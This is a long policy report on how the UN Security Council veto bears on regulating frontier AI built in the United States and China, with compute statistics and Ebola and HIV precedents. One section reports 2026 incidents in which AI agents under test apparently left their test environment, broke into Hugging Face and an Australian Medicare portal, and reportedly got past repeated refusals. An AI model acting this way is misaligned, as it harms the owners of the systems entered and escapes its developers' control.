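# The UN Security Council veto and frontier AI developed in the United States and China

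## How the Security Council acts and how the veto works

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and, under the UN Charter of 1945, primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order economic sanctions, authorise military force and place legal obligations on all 193 members of the UN. Five of its members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of these permanent members (the P5) can veto any Council decision that is not procedural by voting against it. The other ten members are elected for two-year terms and have no veto.

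Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes mainly from companies in the United States and China. If the Council were asked to regulate these systems as a danger to international security, as it has acted against the spread of nuclear weapons, the two governments with the most at stake could each veto the proposal. The veto applies only to some kinds of Council action, however, so their power to block a proposal depends on the kind of action it calls for.

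### Seats and votes

The UN General Assembly chooses the ten elected members by a two-thirds majority, with one vote for each member state. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, three of these seats go to Africa, two each to Asia-Pacific, to Latin America and the Caribbean, and to Western Europe and others, and one to Eastern Europe. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision, but it now needs nine.

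Under Article 27 of the Charter, a procedural decision passes with nine votes in favour from any members. Every other decision needs nine votes in favour "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since its early years, the Council has allowed these decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although the phrase read literally would require all five to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain in certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not in votes on sanctions or force.

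A draft resolution fails if a permanent member votes against it, even if the other fourteen members vote for it. This happened on 18 September 2025, when the United States cast the only vote against a draft on a ceasefire in Gaza (UN News, *Security Council*, 2025).

A draft passes if nine members vote in favour and six abstain, even if all five permanent members are among the six. In January 2020, the Council adopted a resolution on aid deliveries into Syria although four of the five permanent members abstained. A permanent member that dislikes a measure but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can abstain instead of vetoing it.

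The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. On 31 January 2022, Russia and another permanent member voted against holding a public meeting on Russian troops near Ukraine. The meeting still went ahead, with ten members voting for it and three abstaining.

Seven elected members can block a draft by abstaining, because that leaves it with at most eight votes in favour, one short of the nine it needs. On 30 October 2026, a Russian draft to prolong the UN mission in Western Sahara received three votes in favour and one against, with eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026) pointed out in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States did not need its veto because the draft had fallen short of nine votes. In veto statistics, a permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise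 have passed.

The Charter does not define "procedural". Articles 28 to 32, headed "Procedure", cover matters such as where the Council meets, its rules, its subsidiary bodies and which states it invites to speak. The Council has long treated its agenda as procedural too. In 1945 the governments that sponsored the founding conference claimed, in a joint statement that the United Nations reprints in its record of practice under Article 27, that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could then use one veto to have a question classed as substantive and a second to defeat it. The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in the 1940s. It has since fallen out of use, so a permanent member today can expect to lose a dispute over the agenda if nine members vote the other way.

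### From the agenda to a binding order

Getting a subject before the Council is the easiest step. Any UN member may bring a dispute to it, the Secretary-General may raise a matter, and the General Assembly may call its attention to situations likely to endanger peace. If a Council member objects, the others can settle the point by a procedural vote, but they cannot force that member to cooperate. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the president needs every member's agreement on the month's programme of work. In June 2026, under Colombia's presidency, the members failed to agree on one, apparently because China and Russia objected to a single briefing, according to *Security Council Working Methods* by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's business. The Council can meet without a programme, but the episode is typical of how members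 obstruct business without using a veto.

Before the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, Article 39, which opens Chapter VII of the Charter, requires it to determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter's drafters left all three terms undefined. They had in mind one state attacking another, but the Council later applied the article to civil wars and other troubles inside states. The National (2026) described the missing definition as a source of flexibility that has become a source of strain, because in practice the power to define a threat cannot be separated from the interests of the five states that can veto the finding. The Charter therefore allows the Council to find that an AI system threatens the peace, but does not require it to, however strong the evidence.

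The Global Policy Forum's *Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations* sets out the Council's options once it has determined that a threat exists. Under Article 40 it may call on the parties to accept provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. Under Article 41 it may order measures short of armed force. The article mentions cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. Modern measures include arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans on named people. If the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate, or have proved so, it may take military action by air, sea or land under Article 42. It need not try sanctions first. The UN has no army of its own, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use theirs.

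During the Cold War the Council set up only two sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia from 1966 and South Africa from 1977, as Security Council Report noted in *Living with the Veto* (2026).

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The article makes no exception for permanent members, so a binding resolution places the same legal duty on the United States and China as on any other member. Either country can, however, use its veto to prevent such a resolution from being adopted.

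If the Council sets up a body with an expiry date, extending it takes a new vote, and any permanent member can veto the renewal. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) gives the vote as eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions. A measure with no expiry date stays in force until the Council votes to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. Whether the veto can be used to end sanctions or to keep them in place therefore depends partly on whether the Council originally gave them an expiry date.

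### Domestic jurisdiction

A government whose companies develop AI could also object that rules for laboratories on its own soil are its own business. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and how a country licenses its software firms or inspects its data centres looks like a textbook example.

Article 2(7) also contains an exception, under which the principle of non-intervention in domestic matters does not prejudice "the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII". Once the Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace and ordered sanctions, the target state cannot object that the matter is internal. The exception covers only enforcement measures, so it does not apply to a resolution that merely recommends a domestic policy. A permanent member can keep the exception from applying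 to its own affairs by vetoing the threat determination, but other states have no such power.

### What the Council can issue

The Security Council issues several kinds of texts, which differ considerably in legal force and in how much agreement they need. News reports often don't distinguish between them.

| Output | Agreement needed | Legal effect | Can one permanent member stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
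| Resolution containing binding decisions | Nine votes and no veto | All UN members must comply | Yes |
| Resolution that only recommends or urges | Nine votes and no veto | None | Yes |
| Presidential statement | Consensus of all fifteen | None, but it enters the official record | Yes, as can any elected member |
| Press statement | Consensus of all fifteen | None, and it is not a formal Council document | Yes, as can any elected member |
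| Formal meeting or debate | Nine votes, if a member objects | None | No |

Whether a resolution is binding depends largely on its wording. "Decides" usually signals an obligation, while "calls upon" and "urges" usually do not. A reference to Chapter VII is strong evidence that the Council intended to bind states, but its absence does not settle the matter. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and that whether a resolution binds must be judged from its terms, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it invokes. Many resolutions contain a few binding paragraphs among many that only urge action.

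The veto also covers non-binding resolutions, so softening a text from an order to an appeal gives a permanent member less reason to object but leaves it able to block the text. Presidential statements need consensus, which is in one respect harder to get than a winning vote, because any elected member, however small the country, can hold one up. Of the actions in the table, only a debate cannot be blocked by a single member. Members can also arrange informal meetings without the Council's approval. A run of Council discussions on AI is therefore evidence that enough members wanted to talk, but poor evidence that the permanent members would accept an obligation.

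### Why the veto exists

The American, British and Soviet governments agreed on the essentials of the veto at Yalta in February 1945, and delegates argued over them at the founding conference in San Francisco that spring. The negotiators compared the new system with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which the United States never joined. Any member of the League's Council could block action. The veto limited that power to five states and gave the strongest states a reason to join and stay.

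The great powers also wanted a veto because they would supply most of the forces for any enforcement, and they did not intend to let other states commit those forces by outvoting them. In their joint statement at San Francisco, which *Living with the Veto* quotes, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Another worry was that a Council vote to coerce one of its strongest members might start the great-power war the Council existed to prevent.

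Smaller states objected that the arrangement violated the equality of sovereign states. Some added that naming permanent members in the Charter would freeze the distribution of power of 1945, and several fought hard to keep the veto from applying to the peaceful settlement of disputes, but they lost. Tom Connally, an American senator in the US delegation, told delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy in front of them.

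The veto is almost impossible to change or abolish. Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block it. In October 2026 Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, defended the veto as a guarantee against new global threats and rejected attempts to present it as a defect of the system, as the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026).

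The 1945 reasoning for the veto applies closely to regulating frontier AI. The UN's founders did not want any great power to be coerced by a body it had joined, and binding limits on American or Chinese AI developers, imposed against their governments' wishes, would be such coercion.

### How often the permanent members use it

The most recent full table, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), lists 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals.

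| Permanent member | All vetoes | Of these, against applicants for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 |

Three more vetoes followed in the autumn, bringing the total to at least 323. Russia and China each cast one on Iran in September. Russia cast the third on 30 October, blocking an American draft on Western Sahara that had eleven votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). Other tallies differ by a few. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 162 Russian vetoes and 95 American ones as of August 2026. Tallies vary partly because compilers differ on whether to include votes on single paragraphs and two vetoes from private ballots for Secretary-General.

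Security Council Report counted 37 vetoed drafts from 2015 to 2024 and 30 in the previous 25 years, so the annual rate roughly tripled. Seven drafts were vetoed in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, but it cannot reverse them.

France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989. The Soviet Union and Russia have together cast the most vetoes, partly because Moscow blocked membership applications in the early Cold War. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has cast more than any other country since then. China was reluctant to use the veto for decades, and it has cast every veto since 2007 alongside Russia. Vetoes defeated 58 draft resolutions between 2000 and September 2025, of which 37 concerned either Syria or Israel and the Palestinians, according to Sievers and Daws in *Veto statistics adjusted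 to show votes on issues of international peace*.

The Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by the end of January 2026, roughly ten for every proposal that a veto stopped. But this ratio understates the veto's effect, because sponsors who expect a veto often weaken a draft in negotiation or never bring it to a vote, and veto counts leave out those cases. Diplomats call this the pocket veto, and Security Council Report lists documenting it as a possible reform.

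## Where frontier AI is developed and where its risks are located

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. China is second in both. Two governments that hold a veto therefore have authority over nearly all frontier development. But the models can cause harm anywhere, because a model trained in one country can run on servers in a second and damage computer systems in a third.

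### Computing capacity

Companies train and run frontier models in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so the location of the chips largely determines which countries can do this work. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% and assumes it will rise to 15% by 2031, but it draws on Epoch AI's data and so is not independent confirmation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a dataset of more than 500 large machines, puts the United States at 75% and China at 15%.

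The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and outsiders can learn little about China's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Even at the top of the range, China's total would be far below the American one.

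Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, where the local government has authority over the site, but the US government still has authority over the company.

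### Leading models and the American lead

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The "notable" category is broader than frontier models, since a model can qualify by being highly cited or historically important.

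Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many test results into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China accounted for almost all estimated training compute, even when the compute of multinational models was divided equally among the countries involved.

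Estimates of the American lead differ mainly because they measure different things. The smallest come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, according to the Stanford index, as reported by Fortune (2026). The lead had been more than 300 points in May 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing Arena's tests of front-end coding.

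The percentage means little because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, which is close to parity. But people voting on everyday answers may not notice differences that appear only on hard tasks, where the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much wider gap. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

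CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. These results matter more to the Security Council than Arena's user ratings, since a threat determination would rest on what a model can do in an attack. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but Epoch AI's seven-month average, reached separately, is close to CAISI's estimate.

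The American lead may grow. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) estimated that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is the view of American legislators who want tougher rules on Chinese AI, and even if correct, it would not explain all of China's progress.

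According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the United States has three leading frontier developers, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong developers. If both governments accepted a limit on frontier training, Beijing would probably have more companies to supervise.

### France, the United Kingdom and Russia

France has Mistral, the leading European developer of general-purpose models. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 147, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January, scored 139. According to Epoch AI, France is also a minor location for large AI machines, although it was once a leading country in scientific supercomputing.

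Britain's place in frontier AI development depends on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company. Epoch AI lists the company's Gemini models under both countries. The Stanford index credits the United Kingdom with one notable model in 2025 and Google with twelve. Britain can regulate DeepMind's London offices and staff, but Google decides where to train and store Gemini, and it is subject chiefly to American law.

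Russia is not among the seven places in the Stanford chart of notable models for 2025. It has 251 data centres of all kinds, compared with 5,427 in the United States and 523 in the United Kingdom, although according to the index these counts do not reflect the size of each site. Russia has the same power as the United States to veto Security Council rules for frontier AI, but it has no developer near the frontier to protect.

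### What states without a veto control

The American and Chinese industries both depend on hardware from places that have no veto. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, although an American expansion began operating in 2025. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need to print the finest circuits. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, lead the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

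Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's output therefore depends heavily on whether it can buy memory abroad. Epoch AI also calculated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain.

Taiwan is not a UN member, and the People's Republic of China, which has held China's seat since 1971, claims the island as its own. A Council measure aimed at TSMC would need Beijing to vote for it or abstain, and Beijing could object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state.

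Other suppliers and transit points are in Asia, which accounts for 65% of exports of AI-related goods, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That category includes ordinary digital equipment. Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Japan are among the ten largest exporters. Malaysia is probably also a smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

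The Gulf states offer money, land and energy for data centres. Their existing capacity is unclear. Voronoi (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world and Saudi Arabia third, but its figure for the Emirates alone exceeds Stanford's estimate for the whole world, so it probably includes planned sites. These projects are also vulnerable to regional conflict. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the worldwide build-up.

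The Council could order any of the UN members on this list to restrict exports, if the permanent members let the resolution pass. Each government could also restrict exports on its own authority. If a group of them did so, they could slow frontier development in the United States and China, but they would greatly harm their own companies and their relations with both countries.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The developer of an "open-weight" model lets anyone download them, and no supplier can recall the model after that. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The developers of these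 models are based in China, but China does not control the American servers on which the models now run.

### Six layers of location

The Security Council usually deals with dangers located in an identifiable place, where states could carry out measures against them. The state that governs that place is the host state. A uranium enrichment plant has one host state, and so does an Ebola ward, whose host state runs it or allows it to operate and can decide who enters. With frontier AI, a single danger can involve up to six states, each controlling one part.

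| Layer | State that controls it for frontier AI | Ebola ward | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's legal home | Usually the United States or China, through company law, licences and courts | The host state's health authorities, or an aid group it admits | The host state, which usually owns the plant |
| Training site | The state where the data centre stands, and the home state of its owner | The ward itself | The plant itself |
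| Stored weights | The developer's home state while the weights stay secret, and no state once they are public | No counterpart | Enriched uranium in a store that inspectors can count |
| Servers that run the model | Each state where such servers stand | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| User | The user's own state | No counterpart | The government that would use a weapon |
| Victim | The victim's state, which may have no authority over any other layer | Mostly people near the outbreak, until travellers carry the virus | Any state within reach of a weapon |

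The layers are already split between companies, and sometimes between countries. SpaceX's AI arm owns the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. That arrangement stays inside one country, but others cross borders. Epoch AI also reports that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and sanctions checks. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in a third state on American-designed chips, and an inspector sent to China would not find the site where it was trained.

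Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution in California, concludes that nuclear-style inspection cannot work for AI. Nuclear inspectors have large facilities to visit and material to weigh, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds and send them across the world. Koonin adds that a data centre training a dangerous system looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Koonin also lists Iraq, North Korea and Libya among the states that evaded nuclear inspection for a time.

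The largest AI training sites are too big to hide, so training can be tied to a particular territory, though model weights arguably cannot. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track Huawei's Inner Mongolian site from the clearing of the land in 2023. It estimates the site's power supply at 170 megawatts and its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, partly from its cooling equipment. However, satellite images cannot show which model the chips are training, and an inspector would need the host state's permission to find out.

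A leaked model can multiply and cross borders as the Ebola virus does, but it is harder to detect and contain. People infected with Ebola fall ill, doctors can test for the disease, and isolating patients interrupts its spread. A copied model has no symptoms and can sit unused on a disk for years. Once the weights have spread, any remaining measures are up to the states where the users, servers and victims are located.

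### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that takes actions on computers by itself. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

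In the Hugging Face case, the relevant locations were mostly in the United States. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, so the United States had jurisdiction over both the developer and the direct victim. There was no outside user, because OpenAI was running its own evaluation. Other countries had an interest, since developers around the world rely on the platform and its founders are French. But American authorities could investigate the break-in, punish it and order changes at OpenAI without help from any foreign government. The US government could also call the matter domestic under Article 2(7) of the Charter.

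The Australian case crossed a border, as an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in New York on 23 September, the same day the Council met to discuss frontier AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent entered the Medicare Statistics Portal in June and reached non-public as well as public files. Australian officials said it was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

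The known harm was small. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". It is disputed whether the agent broke in at all. Albanese described unauthorised access by an agent that had found a way past repeated refusals. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review of archived versions of the website suggested the site's own code may have directed visitors to the files. OpenAI said only that its models "took actions we did not intend".

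Australia had jurisdiction over the portal, and the United States had jurisdiction over the company. The Australian government responded with a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police. These steps can establish what happened on an Australian server, and Australia could fix the portal itself, but it cannot order changes to how OpenAI trains or tests its agents in California. If it asked the Council for such an order, the United States could veto it. Australia might also struggle to settle the facts, because neither side has released the agent's activity logs and OpenAI probably has the fullest record of what the agent did.

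## Ebola and HIV: Council action that no affected government opposed

When an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government website, Australia was the one with a complaint, but the United States had authority over the developer. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the victims and the host states were the same, and these West African governments asked the Security Council to act. HIV had spread worldwide, so the Council needed no particular government's permission to discuss it. The Council adopted two resolutions on each disease, and all five permanent members voted for all four.

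### The outbreak and the request for help

Ebola is a virus that spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died from it, and without quick treatment it often kills. Scientists first identified it in 1976 in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Outbreaks had been small until one began in Guinea in late 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, received official notice of the Ebola outbreak in March 2014 and declared an international public health emergency in August. Under the International Health Regulations, which govern such declarations, the head of WHO can then issue recommendations to states. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin 2014), written by two WHO lawyers, explains that these recommendations are not binding, but a state that goes beyond them is expected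 to justify itself.

By mid-September 2014, WHO had counted nearly 5,000 cases and more than 2,500 deaths. Cases were doubling about every three weeks, and the true totals were probably much higher, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014).

The affected governments had been asking for help for weeks. On 1 August the leaders of Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire, all members of a regional body called the Mano River Union, met in Conakry with the head of WHO. In their *Joint Declaration of Heads of State and Government* (2014), they acknowledged that no member had sufficient means of its own. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote jointly to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. They asked for a coordinated international effort to end the outbreak, and for support for societies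 and economies hurt by other countries' trade and transport restrictions. Ban forwarded the letter to the Council on 15 September. The same day the Council postponed planned cuts to the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia.

### Resolution 2177

The Council met on Ebola on 18 September 2014. Jackson Niamah, who led a team at a Médecins Sans Frontières treatment centre in Monrovia, told members by video link that his staff were turning people away and patients were dying at the front door. He asked for helicopters and beds, as well as soap and buckets, which many homes in the city lacked.

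Resolution 2177 passed unanimously. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored it, more than any earlier resolution, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The number was 134 according to the Global Observatory, a publication on UN affairs. Sierra Leone was a co-sponsor, according to the draft that the UN Security Council (2014) circulated before the vote. The foreign ministers of the three most affected countries came to New York and welcomed the resolution.

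In the resolution's preamble, the Council determined that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security, a finding it had never before made about a disease. Its reasons were political as much as medical. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars only about a decade earlier, and the Council warned that an uncontained outbreak could lead to civil unrest and undo peacebuilding gains.

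The thirteen numbered paragraphs that follow are much milder than the finding. The Council "encourages", "calls on", "urges" and "requests". It "decides" only once, in the standard closing line that keeps a subject on its agenda. The paragraphs contain no sanctions, authorisation of force or mention of Chapter VII. The Council asked the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and public education. It asked other states for field hospitals, laboratories, airlift and trained staff, and asked the Secretary-General to speed up the work of UN agencies.

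In the resolution, the Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to maintain their links. Frightened governments had imposed the restrictions, which were keeping out medical staff and supplies as well as travellers. The presidents of the three affected countries had asked for these steps, so the resolution put pressure only on other countries, to help the affected ones.

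The Ebola resolution had limited effect. Two months later, Burci and Quirin described compliance with WHO's recommendations as uneven, especially on border closures and commercial flights. Ghana had allowed an air shuttle for health workers to resume before the vote took place. Kenya told the General Assembly the day after the vote that it was reviewing its flight ban. The African Union had already urged its members to reopen, so it is hard to say how much of any change the Council caused.

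### The UN Ebola mission

At the same meeting Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). He set it up on his own authority, though people sometimes credit the Security Council or the General Assembly. On 19 September the General Assembly unanimously adopted *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), in which it "welcomes the intention" of the Secretary-General and asks him to carry it out promptly. The Assembly's approval mattered because the Assembly controls the UN budget. No permanent member could have vetoed the mission at either step, and all five supported it.

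UNMEER depended on governments' consent throughout. The first of its six guiding principles was to "reinforce government leadership". It had its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, and an office in each of the three affected countries, and it could deploy to further countries only "at the request of the Governments concerned". Its staff coordinated work including tracing patients' contacts, safe burials and cash incentives for health workers. The UN put the cost of the whole programme at almost $1 billion over six months. Burci and Quirin call the mission an innovation in UN history because it was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission.

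The epidemic kept growing for some months. United Nations (2015) reported 20,206 confirmed, probable and suspected cases in nine countries by the end of December. Liberia was free of the disease by May 2015, and by the following spring the outbreak was almost over in all three countries. The extent of UNMEER's contribution is doubtful. The Crisis Group commentary *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020) credits the United States with most of the coordination. The Council's attention probably helped more by raising money and keeping some flights running.

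### Ebola in eastern Congo

The second Ebola resolution concerned a 2018 outbreak in a war zone in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Dozens of armed groups operated there, and the UN had a large peacekeeping mission, MONUSCO. That October, attackers killed two Congolese health workers attached to an army unit helping to fight the disease.

The Council adopted resolution 2439 on 30 October 2018. Ethiopia and Sweden led the negotiations, all fifteen members sponsored the text, and the meeting took ten minutes, according to the UN Security Council's *Peace and security in Africa* (2018). WHO had decided not to declare an international emergency yet, so in one sense the Council acted before the health agency did.

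The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2439 (2018)* made no new threat determination about Ebola, however. It recalls an earlier finding that the situation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a whole was a threat, and adds that insecurity was making the outbreak harder to contain. In 2014, by contrast, the Council had feared that the disease would bring back conflict.

The Council praised the Congolese government for its leadership, free health care and daily reports, and mildly requested that the reports be more accurate and transparent. It also reaffirmed the country's sovereignty. It used much harder language on the fighting, calling for armed groups to cease hostilities at once and demanding that all parties to the conflict respect international law and let medical workers through.

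Some people on the ground did not consent, but they were not a government, and no permanent member was willing to defend them in the Council. Even so, the Council added no new means of coercion. It noted the help of MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission, "within its existing mandate".

### HIV, an epidemic with no single host state

In January 2000, when the United States held the presidency, the Council debated the impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. On 17 July it adopted resolution 1308 on HIV/AIDS, which the United States had sponsored. It was the Council's first resolution on any health issue.

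The two Ebola resolutions concerned outbreaks in particular countries. HIV was already a worldwide epidemic, so no government could invite the Council in or keep it out. The Council focused on the soldiers and staff of UN peacekeeping operations, for whom it was responsible and who might catch the virus on a mission or carry it to the local population. It asked the Secretary-General for more training in prevention, and encouraged but did not require states to offer their troops voluntary and confidential testing, counselling and treatment.

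Several members welcomed the Council's involvement but saw limits to its role. Namibia, among the countries hardest hit, said that HIV did not fall directly within the Council's purview, but that the Council could do much to limit the disease in conflict areas by keeping the peace. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, argued that the Council must deal with AIDS because the disease could feed armed conflict, but said that the Council did not have the main responsibility for tackling the epidemic (United Nations, 2000). Ukraine wanted the General Assembly to take the central role.

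Resolution 1983, adopted on 7 June 2011 under Gabon's presidency, went beyond protecting peacekeepers from HIV. The Council encouraged missions to include HIV prevention and treatment in their ordinary work, such as disarming former fighters and reforming armies, and linked HIV to sexual violence in war. Russia supported the resolution but wanted the Council to confine itself to peacekeeping and post-conflict situations.

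The Council described the danger differently in each of the four resolutions.

| Resolution | Subject | How the Council described the danger | Whose cooperation it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000) | HIV and peacekeepers | "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | States that sent troops |
| 1983 (2011) | HIV in conflict and post-conflict areas | One of the most formidable challenges to the development, progress and stability of societies | States that sent troops, and UN missions |
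| 2177 (2014) | Ebola in West Africa | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Three governments that had asked for help, and states that had closed their borders |
| 2439 (2018) | Ebola in eastern Congo | A factor made worse by a conflict that was already a threat | The Congolese government, and armed groups that had not agreed to anything |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* thus refers to a possible risk, and omits the words "international peace" from that passage. Burci and Quirin write that the Council "shied away from" classifying HIV as a threat. News accounts often overlook this difference, as does the UN's own press service. Its *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention, Treatment* (2011) opens with the statement that the Council had reaffirmed its commitment to address HIV as a threat to international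 peace and security, but those words do not appear in the resolution printed further down the same page.

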